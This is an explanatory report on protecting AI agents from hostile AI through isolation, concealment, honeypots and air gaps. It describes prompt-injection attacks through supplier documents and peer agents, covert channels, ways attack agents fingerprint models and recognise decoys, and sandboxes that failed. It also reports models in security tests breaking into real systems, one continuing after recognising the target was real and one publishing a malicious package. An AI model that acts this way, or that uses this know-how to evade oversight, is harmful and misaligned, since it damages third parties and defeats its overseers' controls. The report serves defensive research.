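# Isolation and concealment between AI systems as a defence against hostile AI

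## What it means to hide or isolate an AI system, and from whom

Isolation and concealment are two ways of protecting an AI system from other AI systems. Isolation removes or blocks the paths by which one system can reach or influence another. Concealment keeps other systems from knowing that a system exists, where it is, or what it is. Both ideas are older than AI, but they matter more now that AI systems read each other's messages, bargain with each other, and sometimes break into each other's machines.

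Here, a hostile AI is an AI system that acts against another system or its owner. A person may direct it, an attacker may have hijacked it, or it may pursue a goal that nobody intended. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) calls this the source of intent and notes that the damage can look the same whatever the source, but the remedy differs. The remedy might be tighter user controls for a human operator, for example, or a redesigned training reward for a model that learned an unintended goal. Part of the appeal of isolation is that the defender can set it up without first identifying the source.

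### A purchasing agent and its suppliers

A manufacturer might leave the buying of screws and cardboard to an AI system that deals with similar systems at its suppliers. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which introduces a test environment for bargaining agents, describes autonomous negotiation systems as already in use at scale. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a 2022 article on how Walmart automated negotiations with its suppliers.

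The manufacturer's system is built on a model, a trained network stored as a file of numbers called weights. The company can run as many copies as it likes from that file. Each running copy is an instance with its own task and working memory, so one instance may negotiate over cardboard while another compares prices for screws. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) defines a system as a model together with the software that runs it and provides its other functions. It also describes a "branch", in which two instances share a past. If the company copies an instance halfway through a negotiation and sends the copy to a second supplier, both instances continue from the same memory, including anything the first supplier planted there.

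An instance becomes an agent when it has tools that let it act as well as answer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of network behind most current agents.) The purchasing agent reads its task, picks a tool such as e-mail, receives the result as text, and picks again until the order is sent. The company may run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that software separates from the company's other systems.

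An AI agent can be attacked through what it reads. A supplier's price list, for example, can contain a line telling the buyer's agent to disregard every other quote. Text planted to make an AI follow the planter's instructions is called a prompt injection. The US standards institute NIST (2025) attributes many such weaknesses to the fact that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where AI agents buy and sell, tested six kinds of manipulation by letting businesses write them into their own descriptions. After a prompt injection, some models often sent every payment to the manipulator. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though a more forceful injection still redirected some of Gemini's payments. These were 2025 models, and the differences between them are more informative than any one score because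 they show that a price list that is harmless to one buyer can ruin another.

### Knowledge, access and influence

A hostile AI can have knowledge of its target, access to it, and influence over what it reads or is trained on. Concealment takes away the knowledge, and isolation takes away the access and influence. The three need separate names because an attacker can have any one of them without the others.

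Suppose a competitor's attack agent learns from a trade magazine that the manufacturer buys through an AI agent, and which model it uses. The purchasing agent accepts messages only from twelve approved suppliers, over private connections, and reads nothing else. The attacker may still benefit from what it knows, for instance by rehearsing attacks on its own copy of the same model, but it has no way to deliver them to the purchasing agent.

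A program can also gain access to a company's system without knowing that there is an AI behind it or having any way to influence that AI. For example, a program that scans the internet for open addresses might find the manufacturer's order-status page, send a request and get a reply. An ordinary database program produces the reply, and the model never reads the request.

An attacker can influence an AI system without knowing that it exists or connecting to it. For example, a dishonest supplier can plant an instruction in a public catalogue, and a manufacturer's buying agent can then fetch the text itself, even if the supplier has never heard of the manufacturer. An attacker can even influence an agent before it exists. NIST describes how publishers of training datasets may distribute lists of web addresses, and how an attacker can buy some of the domains and fill them with new content before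 a developer collects the pages.

NIST's own scheme is close to this division. It grades an attacker's knowledge from full (the attacker has the weights) to minimal, and lists four capabilities separately. Query access, the ability to send the model requests, falls under access. The other three are forms of influence: control over documents the model will read, control over training data, and, most directly, control of the model itself, meaning the power to alter its weights.

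Concealment does not protect against the catalogue trap, because the supplier did not aim it at anyone in particular. Isolation stops influence only if it restricts what the agent reads as well as what it connects to. If a company disconnects its agent after training, the agent keeps any influence it absorbed from the training data.

Security researchers often don't count concealment as a defence at all. Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the agent's full source code and default settings, has no access to the machine it runs on, and acts only through messages, files, websites and add-ons that the agent takes in. This assumption fits the open-source agents they studied, whose code anyone can read. It fits less well for a private purchasing agent whose existence and settings the company has kept secret, but secrecy is a poor defence to rely on alone because it fails once the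 secret is out.

### Three adversaries

An outside AI attacker begins without the target's trust and often with little knowledge of it. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Symantec had found such an attacker, an agent designed to carry out a full cyber-attack without human intervention. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes a better documented case. An autonomous agent probed the AI company Perplexity for about two weeks, looking for credentials that would open the AI models Amazon offers through its cloud. An attacker that lacks knowledge can try to make up for it with volume. At its peak, this agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It also tried more than 3,300 possible names for secret files in 14 hours,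 without opening any, and went back to 19 of the 37 lines of attack it had marked as dead ends.

By Perplexity's own account, the controls that held were checks on authorisation and on outgoing requests, so blocked access protected it more than secrecy did. Concealment alone failed another victim, whose developers had deleted a login token from their code without disabling it. The agent found the token in the code's history, and it still worked. An outside attacker therefore tests both concealment and the outermost wall, and it is the adversary against which the manufacturer gains most by keeping quiet about the purchasing agent.

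A hijacked peer is harder to deal with. A peer is another AI system that an agent meets or could meet. In this case it is the agent of a supplier with whom the manufacturer has traded for years, and someone has planted an instruction in it. The supplier's agent can already identify the purchasing agent, has a connection to it, and writes text that it reads, so concealment no longer helps. The defence depends instead on isolation among partners, and in particular on how much a permitted contact can influence the purchasing agent.

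*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) found that every model tested carried out a malicious request when a peer agent made it, even without special wording to get round the model's safeguards. The paper attributes this to models applying a different security policy to other AI agents than to people. The result dates from July 2025 and covers one kind of task, so the 100 per cent rate may not hold for newer models. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated the same pattern outside the laboratory, on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase and the US federal government, among others. One agent picked up a planted instruction and passed it on as an ordinary task, and the next agent carried it out, though it might have refused the same instruction from an unfamiliar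 source. Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec regards the whole class of flaws as prompt injection under a new name, which may be right, but the receiving agent still carried out the instruction. The flaws varied widely in severity, with one in a Rapid7 tool rated 2.7 out of 10 and one in a Google database tool rated 8. Both companies have fixed them.

The person behind the hijacking does not need a connection to the purchasing agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that the compromised agent relays the attack through its normal means of communication, and that in some experiments the planted text copied itself from agent to agent.

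Sibling instances, which are running copies of the same model, are the adversaries that owners are least likely to suspect. The manufacturer might run forty copies of its purchasing agent, one for each supplier, and want to keep them apart so that a supplier's confidential price or trick stays in one negotiation. But siblings share the same weights, and those branched from the same instance also share its earlier memories. An input that turns one sibling hostile will therefore probably do the same to the next. This is a correlated failure, in which several systems fail together from a common cause. Siblings are also difficult to hide from each other, since each is likely to look for a message where the other would leave it.

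This adversary tests the partitions inside a single owner's system and the shared services, such as file stores, that every copy uses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) records such a failure, in which agents that were supposed to work separately used a shared package server to exchange messages. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a convention from computer security that when an attacker controls several machines, the defender assumes they all work together as a single, very powerful adversary. They also argue that agents which are safe individually can make up an unsafe system. A clean test of one sibling is therefore weak evidence that forty are safe together.

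### Keeping a hostile AI in, and keeping one out

People use the words "wall", "sandbox" and "isolation" both for confining an AI that may be hostile, so that it cannot harm what lies outside, and for shielding an AI that its owner trusts from hostile systems outside. A barrier can do one of these jobs well and the other not at all.

The manufacturer's sandbox, for example, stops the purchasing agent from opening the payroll files or deleting the customer database, even if a supplier persuades it to try. It does not block the supplier's messages, because the agent needs price lists to buy anything, and once those are in, nothing further protects it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in coding agents, where the owner's instructions, the user's request, tool output and file contents all reach one model that cannot tell them apart. A sandbox confines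 the whole agent but adds no protection inside it. Since the sandbox must let the purchasing agent place orders, a hijacked agent can still place a bad one, even if the sandbox works perfectly.

A filter that admits only approved senders may still leave the agent free to write to anyone. Pirch and colleagues therefore treat incoming and outgoing traffic separately. They warn that limits on outgoing traffic must cover every route, including web browsing, e-mail and typed commands, since an attacker who finds one closed will use another. Of the four agents they examined, only NemoClaw, which wraps an existing agent in a protective environment, applied network filtering at that level. Li and colleagues found a similar gap on the machine itself. When an agent's file tool blocked a write, the agent could still write the file through the command line, because the check covered only that tool, not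 the whole process.

In the Perplexity case, each of the attacker's worker agents ran in a container, a common form of sandbox, but had open network access, so the container did little to keep it in. The attacker tried to make Perplexity's own servers fetch internal credentials on its behalf, and a check on outgoing requests helped keep the agents out. Controls on outgoing traffic can therefore help stop an attack from outside.

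### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists faced the problem of confining a program long before there were AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, which he called a service, on confidential data. Designers already knew how to stop the service from reading files it wasn't authorised to read, but not how to stop it from passing the customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson named this the confinement problem and noted that a leak is worse than bad work because wrong computations leave evidence in the results, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. Similarly, a manufacturer's accountants can find an overpriced order, but they can't tell from the books whether its purchasing agent revealed the highest price it would pay.

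Lampson then listed ways the service could leak the data. It might remember the data until its owner next called it, write them to a file, or send a message. It might encode them in the bill for its work, which the owner must receive. It might open and close a file in a pattern, which another program could read one bit at a time by testing whether the file was in use. Or it might vary its load on the machine while another program measured the changes in the machine's speed. Lampson introduced the term covert channels for this last kind, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". Later writers widened the term to include stored signals, such as opening and closing a file. A covert channel may be slow and noisy, but Lampson observed that a suitable code can carry a message through it reliably as long as the service has some effect on the machine, however small.

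Lampson's first remedy was total isolation, under which a confined program "shall make no calls on any other program". He called this rule quite impractical, because even a routine request to the operating system can carry a signal. He instead proposed three requirements. Any program that the confined one calls must be either trusted or also confined. The customer, not the service, must determine everything that goes into the remaining channels, including the bill. The operating system must enforce the customer's choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding spurious activity. Lampson answered the objection that customers cannot write their own bills by pointing to industrial purchasing, where the buyer computes the price from the vendor's published terms and issues a purchase order, which the vendor may decline.

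Similarly, the manufacturer's purchasing agent, if hijacked, could signal to a supplier by ordering 1,003 boxes instead of 1,000. If ordinary software sets the quantity by a fixed rule, the agent loses that channel. It can still use others, such as the wording and timing of its e-mails, but each channel the company closes also reduces the agent's freedom to bargain.

Two of Lampson's conditions are hard to meet with present-day agents. He assumed that a confined program keeps nothing between calls, but the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied store long-term notes in files and read them back later. He also required the defender to list and block every channel, though he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. For a customer who could accept some leakage, he suggested the easier course of limiting how much information the covert channels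 could carry.

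## Hiding an AI system and surrounding it with decoys

A company can try to hide four facts about an AI system from an attacker: that the system exists, its address, which model it runs, and how the company defends it. Partners and public records can reveal these facts, as can the system itself, so concealment has to guard against more leaks than the ones Lampson listed. The company can also set up decoys, so that an attacker who has learned some of these facts still has to work out which system is real.

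### That the system exists

An attacker that doesn't know the manufacturer buys through an AI agent has no reason to write an attack for one. It might send the purchasing department a fraudulent invoice, which a human clerk would check, instead of a price list with a planted instruction. Hiding the agent therefore keeps this attacker from using its best method, but doesn't stop the catalogue trap.

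An agent that does business is hard to keep secret, because it gets no offers if nobody can find it. Agents that use A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, publish an "Agent Card", a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. A directory of these cards helps suppliers find customers, but it also gives attackers a list of targets. The manufacturer could show its card only to its twelve approved suppliers, but any of them could leak it. Companies also reveal their agents in job advertisements, press releases and software vendors' success stories. Timing can reveal an agent too, because a buyer that answers a ten-page offer within seconds at three in the morning is probably not a person.

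One objection to this kind of secrecy is that an agent that appears in no register is also hidden from auditors. But researchers at UC Berkeley found in 2026 that models treat a peer differently when they know about it, which gives an owner a reason to hide its agents from each other as well as from outsiders.

### Its address

An attacker that knows about the agent but not its address has to find the address before it can send the agent messages. IPv4, the internet's older numbering scheme, uses 32-bit addresses, so there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, to search. At a million probes a second, an attacker can try them all in about 72 minutes, so an obscure IPv4 address provides almost no concealment.

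The newer scheme, IPv6, uses 128-bit numbers, and a single local network (a subnet) normally has 2^64 addresses, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At the same speed, an attacker would need about 585,000 years to try every address in the subnet. A thousand machines would need 585 years, and a million machines about seven months. These figures assume that the owner picked the address at random. If an administrator numbers the subnet's machines 1, 2, 3 and so on, an attacker who tries those addresses first will find them at once.

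A large range of possible addresses no longer hides a server once its name leaks. People and programs usually reach servers by name, and the domain name system, a public directory, turns a name into a numerical address in a fraction of a second. An attacker that learns the name of the purchasing agent's server can find its address with one query instead of 2^64 probes. Such names are easy to find. When a company obtains the certificate that lets others encrypt their traffic to a server, the issuing authority normally enters the server's name in a log that anyone can search. The name may also appear in old e-mails, published code, or the settings of a supplier's own agent.

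Even specialists in deception can give a decoy away through its name. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack fake services in a laboratory. In 20 of the 60 runs of one experiment, the agent looked up the name for the target's address and found that it contained the word "trap". The researchers had to exclude those runs when counting how many agents saw through the deception.

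### Which model it runs

An attacker that knows which model it faces can practise on its own copy, where nobody sees its failures. Otherwise it has to practise on the live system or prepare for several models at once. Hiding the model may therefore slow an attack more than prevent it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack agent that tried to extract secrets from three models with their default safety settings on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked every secret within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also leaked all three of its secrets. An attacker that didn't know which of these models it faced would still have extracted the secrets, though it might have needed more attempts, giving the owner more chances to notice.

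The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. Pasquini and colleagues built services that an agent could use only after stating which model it ran on, as though the protocol required it. Many agents first gave a false name, usually that of a retired model, so the services rejected well-known false names and let the agent try again. Across 15 models, the first believable name was correct in 84 to 90 per cent of runs, depending on the service.

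They also identified models by their writing. Before handing over some fake credentials, two of the services asked for short texts such as a risk assessment or a notice to a control room. A program broke each text into sequences of two to five characters and gave more weight to the distinctive ones. It then averaged the results for the whole visit and chose the known model with the most similar average. This method needs no retraining when a new model comes out, only a few samples of its writing. On its own, it picked the right model out of 15 in 45 per cent of runs on one service and 54 per cent on the other, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. Using the stated name first and the writing as a fallback raised accuracy to between 90 and 92 per cent, even when the agent had a kind of task the program had never seen.

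An owner can tell its agent to lie about which model it runs on, but this does little to disguise the agent's writing. When Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models to give a false name, the models did so in 92 per cent of runs, and the accuracy of the stated name fell from 95 to 8 per cent. The accuracy of the program that identifies models from their writing fell only from 81 to 77 per cent. This comparison was easier than the main one because it covered six models on tasks and software the program already had samples of.

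In these experiments a defender identified attackers. A dishonest supplier could use the same method to identify a buyer's AI agent, by adding a box to its order form that asks the buyer to explain the request. Earlier studies cited by Pasquini and colleagues suggest that this could work on harmless agents too. Lugoloobi and others could tell which of 14 models was driving a web-browsing agent from the actions and timings that a website records. Sun and others distinguished between five vendors' models with 97 per cent accuracy, using only their answers.

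Timing can also reveal the harness, the software that wraps a model and runs its tools. Pasquini and colleagues left a request unanswered for 150 seconds and noted when the agent's side gave up, because each harness has its own time limit. They also checked whether an agent sent several requests at once or one after another, and whether passwords came back whole or partly blanked out. They used fixed rules based on such signs to tell four harnesses apart, and were right in 92 per cent of runs. A harness often has public source code, so an attacker that identifies it can look up its default settings and known weaknesses.

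The manufacturer could prevent much of this leak by having ordinary software send its orders on a fixed form at fixed times. A supplier would then have little prose and few timings to compare. As with defences against covert channels, the agent would lose some of its freedom to bargain.

### How it is defended

An attacker that doesn't know a system's defences has to find out by trial which attempts fail, and each trial may set off an alarm. But every refusal, error message or delay also gives the attacker a clue about the defences. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an attack agent wrote an attack, studied the response and wrote a better one, over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Only a filter in ordinary program code, which checked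 each answer before it went out, held up, letting no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

In an 1883 essay on military ciphers, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should not depend on keeping its method secret and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Kerckhoffs's principle now means that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is known except the key. Too many people know a design for it to stay secret, and replacing it is slow and expensive. A key is easier to protect because it is short, few people need it, and its owner can change it quickly. By this principle, the output filter should stop even an attacker that has read its code and asks for the secret in a disguised form.

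A random IPv6 address is better treated as part of the design, which an attacker may learn, than as a secret key. Its 64 unpredictable bits make it hard to guess, but the owner has to reveal it to everyone who connects, it appears in every network log along the way, and changing it means telling every partner. If the purchasing agent accepts messages only from senders that prove who they are, a leaked address does the manufacturer little harm.

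### Does secrecy still add cost?

The usual reply to Kerckhoffs is that secrecy need not be perfect to be useful, because it makes the attacker spend time and money. This is true at least for a system that would be secure in the open, which loses nothing by also being hard to find. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe how Halpern and Pass build this point into game theory by counting the computation a player uses against its winnings, so that an attack can be possible but not worth the effort.

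AI attackers weaken this reply, though not everywhere. Expert attackers used to be expensive, so they studied valuable targets, and a maker of metal shelving could expect to be ignored. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, argue that this protection is disappearing. They built a self-spreading program that plans a new attack for each machine it meets. It does this planning on computers it has already taken over, so each further victim costs the attacker nothing. Such an attacker can read even a small company's job advertisements, old code and certificate records, which leak names and used to take a person's time to read.

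Cheap reasoning does not shorten a blind search through 2^64 addresses, however, because a clever attacker needs as many probes as a stupid one unless it finds a clue. Wrong guesses in large numbers are also easy to spot, even when they cost the attacker no money. The agent that attacked Perplexity tried thousands of file names without success. The reply therefore holds for secrets that an attacker can only guess, such as a random address that has never appeared in public, but not for secrets written down where an AI can read them. A company that relies on secrecy to make attacks harder should expect to lose that protection without warning, and should have another defence that works without the secret.

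### The arithmetic of decoys

A defender can make the design of a decoy scheme public and keep secret only which system is real. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a branch of game theory called security games, in which the defender randomizes its actions and the attacker, who knows the probabilities, responds as well as it can. Los Angeles International Airport has used such a model, called ARMOR. The attacker may know how often a guard checks each place but not where the guard is today. Similarly, the manufacturer could announce that only one of its twenty purchasing agents is real, as long as nobody can tell which.

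Suppose the other 19 are decoys and look exactly like the real agent. An attacker that picks targets at random has a 5 per cent chance of hitting the real one first. Each decoy is as likely to come before the real agent as after it, so the attacker contacts an average of 9.5 decoys before it reaches the real one. If each decoy raises an alarm when contacted, the manufacturer has a 95 per cent chance of getting a warning before the attacker reaches the real agent.

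Now suppose that the attacker recognises 90 per cent of the decoys and skips them. About two are left, and the average number of decoy contacts falls to 0.95. If the attacker recognises each decoy independently, its chance of hitting the real agent first rises from 5 to 44 per cent. With d decoys and a recognition rate of r, the average number of contacts is d(1 − r)/2, so the manufacturer would need 190 decoys to get back to 9.5. If the attacker then improved from 90 to 99 per cent, the 190 would do no more than the 19 did. The quality of the decoys therefore matters more than their number. (The calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise a decoy without setting it off and never mistakes the real agent for one.)

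Recognition rates can be very high. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave an AI attack agent a network with a changing mix of real services and honeypots (decoy systems). The honeypots were three well-known free programs that imitate a login server, an industrial controller and a fuel-tank gauge. One version of the agent received only the raw results of its probes and recognised 19 per cent of the honeypots. The other also had a list of known honeypot signs in its prompt and recognised 97 per cent. False alarms on the real service stayed at 0.7 per cent. In the formula above, these rates would cut the average number of decoy contacts from 7.7 to 0.3.

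The two versions of the agent had seen much the same evidence, but the first had not been told what it meant. The disguise lasted only until the attacker had read the published research on it, which is the kind of failure Kerckhoffs warned about. The result covers three models small enough to run on local machines and three widely studied honeypots, so decoys that a company builds for itself may last longer. But many owners don't maintain the standard ones. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey that identified 7,605 honeypots on the internet, using a single message for each, and found that 27 per cent had not been updated for 31 months.

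An intruder can also recognise a decoy by its blocked outgoing connections, which the operator normally blocks so that the decoy can't be used to attack other people. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an attack agent a limited budget and a pool of 8 honeypots and 12 real machines. The agent ranked the targets by how genuine each looked, how serious its weakness was and how much of the budget it had already used there. Once inside a machine, it checked whether the machine could send data out, and left if it couldn't. They report that this policy helped the agent use its budget on real machines, but they had set up the real machines to allow outgoing connections. If a company restricts outgoing traffic everywhere, as it should for other reasons, its real machines will also look like decoys by this test.

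Knowing that decoys are present does not always help the attacker. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an experiment with 130 professional security testers, in which those who had heard that there might be deception made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't tell which targets were false. It is less clear whether doubt slows an AI agent in the same way, but an agent with a good list of the signs of a decoy becomes more accurate.

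### Defensive prompt injection

The first decoys made for AI attackers exploited the attackers' tendency to follow instructions planted in the text they read. In 2024, Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, put their LLM Agent Honeypot on the internet. It looked like a vulnerable server, but its replies contained instructions that an ordinary attack script would ignore. An AI agent might follow them and so reveal what it was. The honeypot also timed visitors' answers to distinguish AI agents from people, who take longer to respond.

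Mantis, also from 2024, went further, according to Cordeiro and colleagues' description. It drew the attacking agent to a decoy with an apparent weakness, then fed the agent text that made it disrupt its own work or even open the attacker's machine to the defender. Pasquini and colleagues note that this last step amounts to hacking back, which makes it unsuitable for general use.

"Cloak, Honey, Trap", by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), relied less on planted instructions. Its defences hid valuable items, scattered fake credentials and created loops that used up an agent's limited memory. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, these defences protected all eleven machines in the paper's tests, and most of the techniques involved no prompt injection.

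In 2026, Pasquini, who led the work on Mantis, and Reworr, who co-wrote the Palisade study, tested a planted instruction against newer models, including Claude Opus 5. The instruction was for attacking agents to report which model they ran on. In 30 runs, the agents sent 27 replies, mostly blank or made up, and none gave the model's true name. When the same service made the model's name a required field, agents gave the true name in 14 of 15 runs. Every agent that met the planted instruction recognised it as a prompt injection during the attack, and more than half then concluded that the whole machine was a trap. One warned in its report that other agents should watch out for it.

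The test used one published wording of the injection, and a different wording might work better. But as developers train models to resist prompt injection, defensive injections will keep becoming less effective, as will hostile ones. The manufacturer should welcome this, because its own purchasing agent needs to resist hostile injections.

### Decoys against current attackers

Decoys without planted instructions have done better, especially when they change during the attack. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, first tested six common kinds of fixed bait against six models. On average, the bait affected fewer than a fifth of the attacker's first 20 steps. They then built a decoy that grows as the attacker explores it. When the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the agent has already seen and includes a clue leading deeper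 into the decoy. A separate program records every invented fact so that the file is the same if the agent returns to it. Across 15 web applications and four attacking models, the decoy took up about half of the attackers' actions. No model successfully attacked the real target in any application within three attempts.

The real target stayed within reach the whole time, though, so this defence works only while the agent chooses the bait. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar system, AgentTrap, reduced the success rate of attacks only from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent.

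Roh and colleagues designed a defence that does not let the attacker choose between the real application and a decoy. Before any attack, an AI planner reads the application's source code, marks up to ten places where an attack is likely, and designs fake pages and fake credentials. A router, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, then monitors each visitor. It treats anyone who uses a fake credential, opens a fake page or sends an attack to a marked place as an attacker. From then on, it sends that visitor's requests to an isolated copy of the application that holds only false secrets, so even an attack that works on the copy gains nothing.

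In a test on 40 web applications with known weaknesses, Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 without the defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, running on a DeepSeek model, broke into 20 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. Criminals and spies were using this attack program within weeks of its release in July 2026. On 20 other applications that had not been used to design the defence, its successes fell from 15 to 0. In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX successfully attacked the copy instead of the real application. In 30 of 110 valid runs, it also told its operator that a planted secret was genuine. Five of those reports called another item a decoy, so the agent could recognise one trap and still be fooled by another. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret.

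The router needed a median of about six requests to identify ARTEX, which could do harm before then. The planner had marked the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans. In the other cases, the defence depended on the attacker touching some other bait first, and in one run the attacker made more than 31,000 requests before touching any. The experiment also gave each attacker a single connection, so the router never had to work out which requests came from the same visitor. On the open internet, an attacker that changed its address would look like a new visitor. Roh and colleagues also did not compare sending an identified attacker to the copy with blocking it, so their results can't show that deceiving it is safer.

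Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, made a similar comparison with a much smaller attacker. The target was a service that leaked its own access key. In 20 sessions without any defence, the AI agent found the key and took the protected records every time. It always failed when Ghifiardi removed the leak, and also when he put a fake key where the real one had been. The decoy added no protection beyond removing the leak, but it let the system detect the agent and shut it out in the 19 of 20 sessions where the agent used the fake key. In an earlier trial, with the real leak still open, the agent ignored decoys placed elsewhere and went straight for the real key. A decoy therefore has to be where the attacker is already going to look, and it can't replace fixing the leak.

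These experiments used one simple target and models with 4 and 9.7 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. A stronger attacker might find a second way in after the first is repaired, and an early alarm could then be much more useful than it was here. This is the argument for tripwires, which OpenAI has also adopted since its 2026 incident. They are most useful against weaknesses the owner doesn't know about and so can't repair.

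Ghifiardi also found that legitimate AI agents can trigger decoys, a problem that older decoys did not have. An alarm on a fake key is supposed to be reliable because honest users have no reason to touch the key. But in one trial, a legitimate agent used a fake key instead of the correct one in its instructions, and lost its access. The manufacturer's purchasing agent could make the same mistake if it found a decoy that looked like a supplier's discount code in a shared folder. Ghifiardi's system cut off access for only 15 minutes, and he recommends such short, reversible penalties wherever honest AI agents may come across decoys.

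## Air gaps and physical disconnection

Decoys and secrecy leave the real system within reach of an attacker that finds it. An air gap removes the connection, so finding the system is not enough to reach it. The manufacturer can't air-gap its purchasing agent, because the agent has to write to suppliers. It could air-gap the computers that control its metal presses, or an AI system that works on unreleased designs.

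### What counts as an air gap

*Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data "only manually, under human control". Under this definition, a network still has an air gap if its staff bring in software on a memory stick every week, provided that nothing crosses without them.

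The wording does not mention radio. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) is a reply to a colleague in a standards group for web certificates who had suggested adding "or wirelessly". Without those words, a computer with no cable but Wi-Fi switched on could pass the first half of the test.

NIST's definition of *logical perimeter* records a second usage of "air gap", as the point where a suitable person reliably reviews a system's output. In this sense, there is no air gap if a clerk copies an AI's output onto a memory stick without reading it, even if the AI's computer is not connected to any other.

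Sellers use "air gap" more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists physical, logical and cloud air gaps, and describes the last two as easier to keep up to date but less secure. A logical air gap separates systems with software but leaves the cables in place, so it does not meet CISA's first condition.

A data diode keeps a physical connection but lets data travel in only one direction (NIST, *Data Diode*). A common design puts a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, with no fibre running back. Ordinary network programs stop sending if they receive no replies, so the hardware usually comes with software. According to NIST's *unidirectional gateway*, this software copies databases across and imitates the servers the programs normally communicate with, while the hardware remains physically unable to return anything.

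A diode's protection depends on which way the owner installs it. If it points outwards, the manufacturer's presses can send temperature readings to an AI system in the office, and no command can come back through the diode. A hostile program inside could still send secrets out. If it points inwards, a design system can receive price lists without leaking the designs, but a prompt injection in a price list can still get in.

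A firewall rule that blocks the internet is weaker than either device, because it works only while every machine that enforces it has the right settings. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research company Gartner, recommends such rules as one way to build a sandbox for agents. She adds that companies should check for open ports that lead out of the sandbox, or consider a full air gap.

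### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows what can happen when those settings are wrong. The company had given its Claude models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden information. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that provided the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected to the internet.

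The earliest incidents date from April 2026, and neither company noticed until late July. By then OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, and Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems. These systems belonged to three organisations.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name on the internet. It took login credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it did not stop. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real.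 It then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The prompt probably made matters worse, because a model that believes it has no internet connection has a reason to treat every machine it can reach as part of the exercise. Anthropic accepts that an accurate prompt might have led to different behaviour, and that checking every path to the internet beforehand would have helped.

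Anthropic distinguishes these incidents, in which Claude went through an open path, from OpenAI's, in which the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. But both companies had relied on software to block the internet. A practice network on separate machines, with no cable or radio link to the outside, would have contained all six Claude runs whatever the models believed. Staff would have had to carry in each new exercise by hand. After the incidents, Anthropic temporarily halted some AI training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which probably disrupted its work more than carrying in exercises would have.

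Other owners have made the same mistake about networks that matter more than a test. *Firma řízená agenty*, an article in the Czech magazine Computertrends, cites a CISA report on election systems, which found that the air gap was often only assumed to exist. CISA's testers took full control of those networks within hours or days. The article also describes a July 2026 attack on more than 30 small water systems in Minnesota, whose control units were connected through mobile modems with default passwords. Someone inspecting the cables could easily miss such a modem, so an owner also has to look for radio links.

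### What people carry across

Data still crosses an air gap, because the systems behind it need new software and data. Staff usually copy these onto a removable device such as a USB drive and carry it across, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes. Suppliers also deliver computers with software already installed, and maintenance engineers bring their own laptops. An attacker can try to plant something in any of these and wait for an honest person to bring it in.

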